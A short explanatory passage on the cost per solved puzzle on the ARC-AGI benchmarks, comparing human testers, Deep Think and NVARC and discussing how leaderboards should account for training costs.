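The two Berman figures come from *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026). The system in Land's *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) held the ARC-AGI-2 record in early February 2026, shortly before Deep Think beat it at about a third of the cost.

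Human testers would cost roughly $1.45 per solved ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, assuming a wage of $20 an hour and using their median time of 2.3 minutes and success rate of about 53%. Deep Think cost about $16 per solved puzzle, and NVARC, the winner of the 2025 contest, cost about 83 cents. However, NVARC solved only a quarter of the puzzles, presumably the easier ones.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* treats cost per task as a key measure of efficiency. mvakde objects that the leaderboards count the cost of training for small networks but only the cost of answering for language models. Suppose a language model cost $100 million to train. Spread over a billion tasks, that adds 10 cents to each, but spread over the 240 hidden puzzles, it adds more than $400,000 to each. The first calculation is right for a model that people use for everything, while the second would be right only for a model built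 to pass the test. The part of a commercial model's training that consisted of practice puzzles is closer to the second case. Companies don't publish how large that part was, so outsiders can't work out the true cost of a solved puzzle.
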